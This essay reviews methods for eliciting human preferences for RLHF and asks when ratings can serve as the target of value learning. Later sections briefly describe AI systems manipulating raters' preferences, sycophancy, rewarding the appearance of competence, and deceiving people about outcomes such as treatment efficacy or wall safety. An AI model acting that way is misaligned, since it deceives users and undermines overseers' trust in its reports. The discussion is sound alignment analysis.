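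Letting raters reject both replies works only if the developer keeps rejections in their natural proportion. Suppose raters reject both replies 70% of the time, and reply A scores −1.2. If the developer discards rejections until they make up 30% of the data, A's score rises to +0.5 and an unacceptable reply looks acceptable. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rejection rate for a prompt as a sign that the model seldom answers it well. The developer can then look for unmet preferences in those prompts.

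Raters can also grade each reply separately, and a reward model can learn to predict the grades. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that such grades are comparable across prompts, while Bradley–Terry scores are not. If raters gave every condolence a low grade and gave recipes high grades, this would show that the model is worse at writing condolences than recipes.

Grades are less sensitive than comparisons to small differences, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade two replies on five-point scales and then compare them. The grades and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness grades and the strength of preference. But when both replies had the same helpfulness grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

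RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two replies. The best model trained only on helpfulness grades scored 93.0 out of 100, about the same as the best one trained only on comparisons, which scored 92.7. Training on both raised the score to 94.1. The test checks only which reply ranks higher, so it can't show whether a low predicted grade means that people would be dissatisfied.

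### Writing and editing replies

If the believer writes the condolence she wants, the developer can train the model to imitate it, or pair it with one of the model's replies and record hers as the preferred one. Either way, the training data contains a reply that the model might never have written.

Editing a reply takes less effort than writing one from scratch, and the result can be easier to learn from. If a rater adds one line of scripture to a secular reply, the two versions differ only in that line, so her preference for the edited version can be attributed to it. A reply she writes from scratch also differs in length, tone and much else, so the reward model might learn to favour human-sounding prose instead of religious content.

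Other raters still have to compare the edited and original versions before the developer can estimate the gap in score for people in general.

Writing is slow and many people do it badly, so it can help to let them judge what others have written. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes "collective dialogues", run by Konya and colleagues, in which participants proposed policies and voted on each other's statements, including ones they couldn't have written themselves.

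### Explaining a choice

A rater who picks the warmer of two secular replies can add, "Kind, but I missed any mention of God." She has now asked for something neither reply contained, which she could not do by choosing between them. NVIDIA's annotators and the raters for Community Alignment wrote reasons like this, but such comments are hard to train on.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write an annotator's reason and then name the better reply. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0. Writing reasons lowered the score most on mathematics and coding questions, from 90.9 to 84.9. It raised the score slightly on close pairs of chat replies, from 80.0 to 82.2.

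The model in this experiment used reasons only to choose between two replies, so a wish for something absent from both had little effect. The developer could make better use of the believer's comment by drafting a third reply that mentions God and asking people to judge it. That would also guard against unreliable reasons, since most of the people in Wu's experiment accepted choices they had never made.

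### Feedback on features

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which option they preferred and which features mattered to them. In their main task, people chose between mushrooms that varied in six ways, including colour, smell and weight. If someone prefers mushroom A and mentions only its colour, the method infers that the other five features were irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps those five features between the two mushrooms in every combination, still counting A as the winner, which turns one comparison into up to 32.

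One study had 36 people in three groups of 12, who each answered 30 questions. The first group compared whole mushrooms, the second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described which features were important. Reward models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when only a few features mattered.

The second group found the task harder than the first group did and took longer, but the third group, which had the most to do, showed no significant increase in difficulty or time. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that descriptions add no difficulty or time. Participants were also following scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can communicate a rule they know but didn't test whether they know their own tastes.

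Inferring a preference from what someone leaves out is risky when the options are limited. If the believer picks the warmer of two secular replies and mentions only warmth, her silence about religion is no evidence that she doesn't care about it. Peng and colleagues swap only feature values that appear in the pair, so they would draw no conclusion about religion. They also describe a bolder version in which unmentioned features can take any value, which would wrongly record that she prefers a warm secular reply to a brisk religious one.

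### Correcting what the system inferred

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that lets people check its conclusions about them. A language model first listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then grouped the reasons into ten dimensions. These included privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, and humour and emotional depth for films. The system then used each person's 20 choices to estimate how much they cared about each dimension.

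The researchers ran one study on dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. One group in each study only made choices. After each choice, the others also saw three statements about what it implied, such as that they love emotional films. Some of them could keep or remove each statement, and the rest could adjust it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system then fitted each person's choices while staying close to the preferences that person had confirmed, and the researchers measured how well it predicted choices left out of the fitting.

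| What was added | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| The ten dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing statements, compared with choices alone | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adjusting statements, compared with choices alone | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the comparisons in the last two rows used the ten dimensions. Corrections helped most when the system had received only a few choices. The median session lasted 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films.

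People generally preferred the summary of their tastes that reflected their corrections. This included people who kept or removed statements about films, even though their answers had not improved the system's predictions. So people can approve of a description of themselves that doesn't predict their choices any better.

The method also limits what people can express, because it shows them statements only about the dimensions on which the two options differ most. People comparing two secular condolences, for example, would not see a statement about religion. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 dimensions for chatbot replies, such as conciseness and structure, but these captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The researchers did not test the chatbot dimensions with people.

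### Questions from a language model

Developers can ask people about things that none of the model's replies contain. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes. It asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for people to judge. GPT-4 then read the transcript and predicted the person's answers to new cases. This required no training, though a developer could use such predictions as training labels, with some extra error.

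The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Interviews led to better final predictions than these paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the result for stealing bread was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

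If GPT-4 asked the believer whether she wanted a reply that drew on her faith, her answer would reveal the preference before anyone had written such a reply. But a model that rarely writes religious condolences may also rarely ask about religion. An open question would let her raise it herself. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained to ask about films asked about broad topics such as genre before details such as humour and atmosphere. Starting broadly seems sensible when the developer doesn't know what is missing.

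Other researchers have trained models to ask better questions, but often with simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises unhelpful questions and adds a step that summarises the answers. Its data came from GPT-4, and the researchers acknowledge that real people could respond differently. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers well about articles and email addresses, but not about moral questions. Success with simulated users is therefore weak evidence that a method would uncover real people's values.

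An interview might also change what people want. Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. Longer discussions can have more influence. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of people who discussed US political issues with a language model, for ten minutes on average, said the conversation had changed their views. Those people were discussing politics, not being interviewed about their tastes, but asking a mourner whether a prayer would comfort her could still make her want one when she hadn't before.

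### Drafting new options from people's own words

The ballot in the 2016 Brexit referendum offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and making a clean break. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a method in which a language model writes new options based on what people say.

They tested it on abortion policy in August 2024. One hundred US residents explained their views in writing and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate statements they had not seen, and drafted statements for groups of people with similar views.

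To find five statements for 100 people, the process first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, which favors statements that at least 20 people like a great deal. It assigns that statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most, then repeats the search with the remaining 80. If GPT-4o found these statements and predicted people's ratings perfectly, the result would satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Under this condition, if every member of a group of at least 20 people would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, then at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least that highly.

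This protects minorities better than training a model to give the single most popular reply. If 20% of mourners want the same kind of religious condolence, one of the five options has to satisfy at least some of them about as well as that condolence would. The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than 20%.

GPT-4o's predictions differed from people's actual ratings by 0.93 points on average, but when two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Because these predictions were imperfect, Fish and colleagues asked 100 new people to rate the five statements. They then assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

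That figure is impressive, but the matching helped, since five varied statements give most people something to agree with. When GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements in one go, 78 people were as satisfied, so much of the benefit may come from using people's own words, and less from the careful selection. People also spent a median of 26 minutes writing, far longer than it takes to compare two replies.

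In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) reduce this burden by using text that people have already written. The developer limits the total length of the statements instead of fixing their number, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the language model's errors grow. In tests on drug reviews and comments from an online deliberation, their system did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

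Other systems let people respond to a draft before a final vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,034 people in the UK discussed public policy in groups of about five. In about 20 minutes, they wrote opinions, chose among statements drafted by a language model, criticised them and then chose a final statement. Criticising the drafts lets people say what is missing from them.

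*Habermolt* (2026) relies more on AI. It gives people AI representatives, and when the researchers compared ways of drafting statements, AI judges decided which statement represented each person better. This is cheaper than asking people, but the earlier experiments are convincing because they asked people.

These projects aimed to summarise opinions about policy, not to train chatbots. A developer could use the same method by drafting condolences from what mourners say they want and adding them to the responses that people rate.

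### Recognising an answer you could not have described

People often can't say what they want, which is the main objection to asking them. Developers adopted comparisons partly because people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. For example, a mourner may not know what words would comfort her until she reads them.

One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, predictions based on people's written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about those people. This could be chance, but it fits the objection that people misdescribe their preferences. If they do this for email addresses, they may well do it for subjects like grief too.

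Open questions, written replies and free-text reasons depend on people finding the right words. So does naming important features, though a list makes it easier. To confirm an inference, people only have to recognise it, but the film experiment shows that recognising a plausible description of your taste is different from recognising something you would choose. Rejections and grades meet the objection because they need no words, but they leave the developer guessing what to offer instead.

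The objection is much weaker when people's words are used only to produce drafts, which other people then judge. Voting on other people's statements works this way, and so do Fish and colleagues' trial and the UK experiment. One of Li and colleagues' interview methods also comes close, because GPT-4 invents concrete examples for people to accept or reject. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on each other's statements alongside the model's. Participants would adopt the model's statements only if none of their own represented a large enough group of them better.

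Only a few people then need to be able to describe a preference. Suppose 40% of people would like a prayer in a condolence, but only one in ten of them would think of adding it. If 50 people edit a secular reply, there is still an 87% chance that at least one adds a prayer, and others who would like one can recognise it later. A preference would remain hidden if nobody could describe it and no model happened to write a reply that reflected it.

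### A small test for the grief prompt

A developer could use this division of labour to look for unmet preferences about replies to the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". 50 people read a warm secular reply, A, and edit it until they would be glad to receive it. If several add a line of prayer, the developer makes one version of A with a typical line of prayer and another with an equally long secular line, so that length alone can't explain the result.

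Next, 400 new people each write a sentence about what they would want in a reply, before seeing any. Each then chooses between reply A, reply B (which is brisk and secular), one of the two new versions, and "none of these". The developer randomly chooses which new version each person sees and varies the order of the replies. If editing takes five minutes and choosing takes three, paying everyone $16 an hour would cost about $390.

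The results might look like this, with 200 people in each group.

| Choice | Group shown the extra secular line | Group shown the prayer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 28% |
| B | 20% | 17% |
| A with the added line | 15% | 40% |
| None of these | 30% | 15% |

Adding the prayer to the options lowers the rejection rate from 30% to 15%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the difference. When the prayer is available, 40% of people choose it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 15% of all people choose the prayer but would have rejected every secular reply, and the other 25% choose it but would have accepted a secular reply. A "none" button alone would therefore have missed most of the people who prefer the prayer.

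The opening sentences show how many of these people could have described what they wanted. Suppose 80 people choose the prayer, but only 30 of them mentioned religion beforehand. Some of the other 50 may have formed the preference while reading, so the developer could ask them to choose again a week later, with a different secular reply in place of B.

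## When can ratings be treated as the target of value learning?

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people value so that an AI system can act on it. If ratings are the target, a system succeeds when people rate it highly. Ratings can instead be treated as one source of evidence about what people value, and the system then succeeds when it does what they value.

### A wall that might hold up the house

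A homeowner describes a wall to a chatbot and asks if she can knock it down. In one reply, the chatbot says yes and explains how, clearly and confidently. In the other, it says that nobody can be sure from a description and suggests hiring a structural engineer. Of 1,000 raters, 700 prefer the confident reply, but none of them can tell whether the wall supports the floor above.

If ratings are the target, the developer should train the model to write the confident reply. If they are evidence, the developer should compare how people would have voted if the wall were safe to remove with how they would have voted if it weren't. Since the raters can't tell whether it is safe, about 700 would have picked the confident reply either way, so by Bayes' rule the votes don't change the odds. Suppose the odds were even, and an engineer who is right nine times in ten inspects the wall and says it is holding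 up the house. The probability that it is safe to remove then drops from 50% to 10%, and the developer should train the model to give the cautious reply.

The two uses also give a system different incentives to influence raters. When ratings are the target, a system gains as much from making people easier to please as from giving better answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out more generally that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. When ratings are evidence, a rating that the system obtained by swaying the rater reveals little about the answer, so the system gains nothing by swaying her.

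Standard RLHF uses ratings as both evidence and a target. The developer fits a reward model by treating each choice as noisy evidence of a response's score, then tunes the system to raise that score.

### Why should a rater's opinion count?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three reasons a developer might follow raters' judgments. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, which means their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

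| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | Can the developer overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Noise | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is probably wrong | Yes, with better evidence |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Part of the finding | Yes, with better evidence |
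| Authority | A random or representative sample | A dispute to settle fairly | Not just because the developer disagrees |

The case for treating ratings as the target is strongest when raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne thinks it implausible that an individual rater has any such authority just from doing the job. A group could gain it by representing the public, provided the developer also agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT to infer what users meant, which is closer to supplying evidence than to exercising authority.

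Coyne compares a group that has authority with a "mini-legislature". Even such a group would have limited power if it could only choose between model outputs, like a parliament that can vote only on bills the government has drafted. To decide what a model should do, the raters would also need a way to propose their own replies.

### Improving a product step by step

Many developers don't claim to be learning human values. Lambert writes that RLHF research in practice aims to improve performance on specific skills, not to measure how well a model matches specific values. For improving skills, it may be enough to know that people prefer the new version to the old one.

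Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends this on moral as well as practical grounds. Political philosophers have long debated whether reformers need to picture a perfectly just society before they can improve an unjust one. Pattison thinks they don't, and offers RLHF as an example. Developers collect judgments of better and worse, reduce known harms such as hate speech, and repeat.

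Pattison argues that knowing the ideal may not help anyone rank the alternatives, because the option most like the ideal isn't always the next best. Suppose a Jewish mourner would most like a reply with a Jewish prayer. A reply with a Christian prayer has more in common with that ideal than a secular reply does, yet she may prefer the secular one. Asking her to compare the two would avoid the mistake of ranking them by their similarity to her ideal.

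This is a good argument for using comparisons, but it applies only to problems that people notice. In the version published in 2026, Pattison says such methods make progress by targeting manifest harms. Raters can see hate speech, but they usually don't notice that a prayer is missing. A change that most people consider an improvement can also make a preference even harder to notice. In the earlier example, tuning on accurate scores cut religious condolences from 2% of replies to 0.035%.

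### Looking for an underlying utility

A more ambitious view is that each person has a utility function, which assigns a number to how much she values each outcome, and that her choices are noisy evidence of it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this view to the economic theory of revealed preference. The view is very useful because it lets a developer combine different kinds of evidence about the same utility function, such as choices, edits and answers to questions. It also gives a system that is still unsure about that function a reason to ask the person.

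*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest critique of this approach. One problem it raises, which Armstrong and Mindermann described in 2018, is that we can't use a person's choices to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. If a developer reverses the signs of both the scores and β (choice sharpness) in the Bradley–Terry formula, every prediction stays the same. A person who likes warm condolences and usually picks what she likes therefore fits the data exactly as well as a person who hates them and usually picks what she hates.

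We reject the second explanation because of what we already know about people, not because of the ratings. Milder versions of it are harder to reject. For example, raters who keep choosing confident answers may like confidence, or they may be failing to notice errors.

A person may also have no complete ranking for the developer to discover. Suppose a rater picks a comforting reply and a candid one equally often. The developer then fixes a clumsy sentence in the comforting reply, and the rater prefers the corrected version to the original 73% of the time. If each reply had a single score, she should also prefer the corrected version to the candid reply 73% of the time. If she still picks each half the time, she may have no fixed rate at which she trades comfort against candour. (She might also just find the small correction harder to notice beside a very different reply.)

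Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh one quality against another. They don't expect scores learned in one context to hold in others, or to represent what is good for a person overall.

### What people would want if they knew more

The homeowner likes the confident reply because she thinks it is true. If she learned that the wall was holding up the floor, she would want the other reply. Because of cases like this, some people argue that the target should be what a person would want if she were well informed and had thought carefully. The philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed related theories of ethics in the 1950s, and in 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition.

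Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. The idea makes sense when a person's preferences change because she learns a fact or notices a mistake in her reasoning. But someone might take up the violin partly so that she will come to love music she now finds dull. Her later taste doesn't correct her earlier one, so more information wouldn't settle which of the two a system should serve.

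There is also a practical difficulty in that nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection. Somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate may reflect the estimator's values more than hers. The believer might decide on reflection that she doesn't want a prayer from a machine, but a secular developer learns nothing about her by assuming so.

### Standards instead of preferences

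Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume she knows what someone wants or pretend that a hard choice is easy. She helps people make informed choices without manipulating them, and refuses to help them hurt others.

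In their view, RLHF already works more like this than its developers say. Raters usually answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions. Their answers are evidence of whether the reply meets that standard, not necessarily of what the raters would want for themselves. But RLHF treats every answer the same way, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that it does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a surface preference.

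Other researchers have proposed different standards. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue for principles that come from a fair process and that a developer can justify publicly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that standards suited to a role may sometimes override preferences. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want systems to aim at competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law. They would leave tone, language and many legitimate disagreements about values to people's preferences. They also criticise negotiated standards, because a negotiation among people with bad values could endorse those values.

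People disagree about standards as well as replies. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give enough justification or political legitimacy to answers on which people reasonably disagree. In constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers according to written principles. Pattison answers the charge that RLHF lacks fixed principles by arguing that this is a strength, because developers can keep revising their judgments.

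Changing the target of value learning doesn't widen the set of replies that people rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on people's judgments of ideal assistance, but those people could still be choosing among replies that a model wrote. Written standards have an advantage here because they can describe behavior that is missing from those replies. For example, an instruction to ask what a mourner believes before comforting her can guide a model even if none of its sampled replies includes that question.

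### Settling for what is available

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel gives three reasons not to align AI with the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. People sometimes want things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and their preferences can adapt to the options available to them ("adaptive preferences").

The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* describes adaptive preferences, in which a person's wants shift to fit what she can get, without her intending it. The title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics advised, and from learning. Someone who has tasted the grapes and found them sour will still dislike them when they are within reach,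 but the fox would probably change its mind. If a policy is judged only by whether people's wants are satisfied, keeping the grapes out of reach doesn't count against it once the fox no longer wants them. Elster saw this as a serious problem for utilitarianism.

The economist Amartya Sen applied similar reasoning to poverty. People who have been poor for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small comforts and stop wanting what seems impossible, so satisfaction surveys can make severe deprivation look mild. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions and didn't think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme informed them, so their earlier lack of complaint, though sincere, wasn't evidence that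 they had enough to eat.

Choosing between two condolences is a far milder case, but ratings can mislead for the same reason. A believer who has only ever read secular condolences from a chatbot may stop expecting it to offer a prayer, and give a warm secular reply the highest rating. Elster's distinction suggests that the developer could test whether she has adapted by offering her religious replies for a few weeks. If she starts choosing them, her earlier contentment probably depended on not having them. If she tries them and goes back to the secular reply, her preference for it is better informed.

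Discounting what people say they want can easily become paternalistic. Whoever decides which preferences are adaptive may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a symptom of deprivation. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued that many women who go along with restrictive customs know what they lose by it and are making the best bargain they can. Giving up an impossible wish can also be healthy, as when a widower stops hoping every evening that his wife will come home.

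Nussbaum's answer was to give people real options and let them choose. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as someone who is starving, but she could eat if she wanted to. Similarly, a developer who suspects that a religious user has adapted her preferences to the available replies can add a religious reply and let her choose. Sending her a prayer on the assumption that she secretly wants one would be paternalistic.

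Training a system to improve people's welfare can even lead it to deceive them. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system scored only on outcomes could learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because hopeful patients are more likely to stick to it. They call this the mirror image of sycophancy, in which a system deceives people to win their approval. They conclude that honesty has to be a fixed limit rather than one goal to weigh against others.

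### What has to hold for ratings to be enough

Ghafouri and colleagues list three conditions under which ratings reasonably measure people's preferences. Raters must understand the question the same way, they must have stable views, and the rating interface must capture those views without distorting them. All three can hold even if the reply people would like best isn't among the candidates. To use ratings as a target, a developer also has to consider which replies people saw and how far training will take the model from them.

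The table lists five conditions. Each is easier or harder to meet depending on which kind of "true preference" the ratings are supposed to represent.

| Condition | Preference among the replies shown | Stable ranking of all possible replies | Preference after information and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of candidates | Any set will do | The ratings cover every kind of reply that people might rank highly | They also cover options people would think of only after reflection |
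| Ability to judge | Raters notice the differences they care about | The same, for every kind of reply | Raters also know the relevant facts or can see the results |
| Stability | People choose the same reply when they see the same set again | The order of two replies doesn't depend on the others | The choice also survives new information and time to think |
| Agreement or fair aggregation | Needed only to speak for more than one person | Needed for any shared ranking, with some allowance for how strongly people feel | The same, plus a reason why these people should decide |
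| How far the model moves | It keeps to replies like those people compared | It goes no further than new ratings confirm | It also doesn't change people's preferences in ways they would object to |

A failure may leave no trace in the training data, so the developer has to look for it. The small test for the grief prompt, which added a prayer to some of the sets, does this for the range of candidates. If people often pick the added reply, the range is too narrow. If 300 people see it and none picks it, probably fewer than 1% of similar people would. The test covers only replies that somebody thought to add, so raters should also be able to reject the whole set. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that raters who compared outputs mostly did not have that option.

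Planted mistakes can test whether raters can judge answers. An expert copies a correct answer and adds one factual error to the copy. If raters pick the correct version about half the time, their choices contain no information about that kind of error. If they pick it less than half the time, training on their choices would make such errors more common.

To test whether preferences are stable, the developer can change one reply in a set of three and see whether people still rank the other two the same way. To test whether they are reflective, the developer could give raters the strongest argument for each reply, wait a week and ask again.

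A developer can test whether raters agree by fitting separate reward models to different groups of raters and checking whether the models rank the same reply first. The developer can also change how often each kind of candidate appears in the data and refit the scores, since a shared ranking shouldn't depend on how common each kind is. Kirk and colleagues found that many papers aimed for "high-quality" text without much discussion of whether people agree on what that is.

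Agreement among raters doesn't make the result fair to everyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories, because the copyright holders have a claim too. Similarly, if most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, averaging their judgments of harm will miss it. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, or giving copyright holders a veto.

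The developer can check whether the model has moved too far from the original by asking people to compare the two models' replies. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new replies 80% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time, its scores are no longer reliable for the new replies. The developer should then collect more ratings or go back to an earlier version.

### Choosing between two summaries

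Someone who reads a two-page article and then compares two summaries of it can check both against the article for mistakes and omissions. Most good summaries of a short article make much the same points, so a model's own outputs are less likely to exclude a summary she would much prefer. The task is also narrow enough for a single score to make sense.

Ratings can reasonably serve as the target here for all three kinds of preference, as long as the developer tunes the system only modestly and keeps confirming the gains with new ratings. People are most likely to disagree about length, since a busy manager and a student revising for an exam need different summaries. The developer can handle this by including the reader's purpose in the prompt and collecting separate ratings for each purpose.

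The same task becomes much harder if the summaries cover a 300-page report the rater hasn't read. She can still tell which summary is clearer, but not which one left out the most important finding.

### Advice on grief

Ratings of condolences are much less suitable as a target. The range of candidates is too narrow, and some people form their preferences while reading them. If 40% of people want a prayer and 60% don't, no single reply can suit everyone. The raters also may not be grieving, and may not know what they would want if they were.

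The ratings still show which available replies people prefer, and a developer could use them to make condolences warmer. But a good assistant that doesn't know what a mourner believes might ask her, or offer two kinds of comfort and let her choose. That behaviour might lose a side-by-side comparison, because a rater who isn't bereaved may prefer a finished condolence to a question.

The mourner has a strong claim to choose words for herself, so her choice deserves more weight than that of a hired rater, who has no obvious right to decide what everybody else will read. Her choice can be the target of value learning for her own conversation, provided that she can ask for something the model didn't offer.

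### An answer the rater can't check

For the homeowner's question, ratings fail as a target mainly because the raters can't judge the answers, and fixing the other conditions wouldn't help. A wider candidate set would show raters more convincing answers that they can't judge, and a bigger panel would miss the same errors. Kazeev and Phan argue that people who can't assess an answer fall back on its fluency, confidence and length, so training on their ratings rewards the appearance of competence. They don't test this claim, but researchers could test it for any particular group of raters by planting mistakes in the answers.

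They would score such answers by results instead. A developer could collect descriptions of walls that engineers have inspected and check the model's answers against the engineers' findings. The developer would also need to check honesty separately, because a system scored only on whether houses stay standing could learn to tell every homeowner that her wall holds up the roof.

Ordinary raters would still be useful. Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into separate questions and choosing the right people for each. If the model writes four answers about the wall, engineers could remove the two that are wrong, and homeowners could then choose the clearer of the remaining two.
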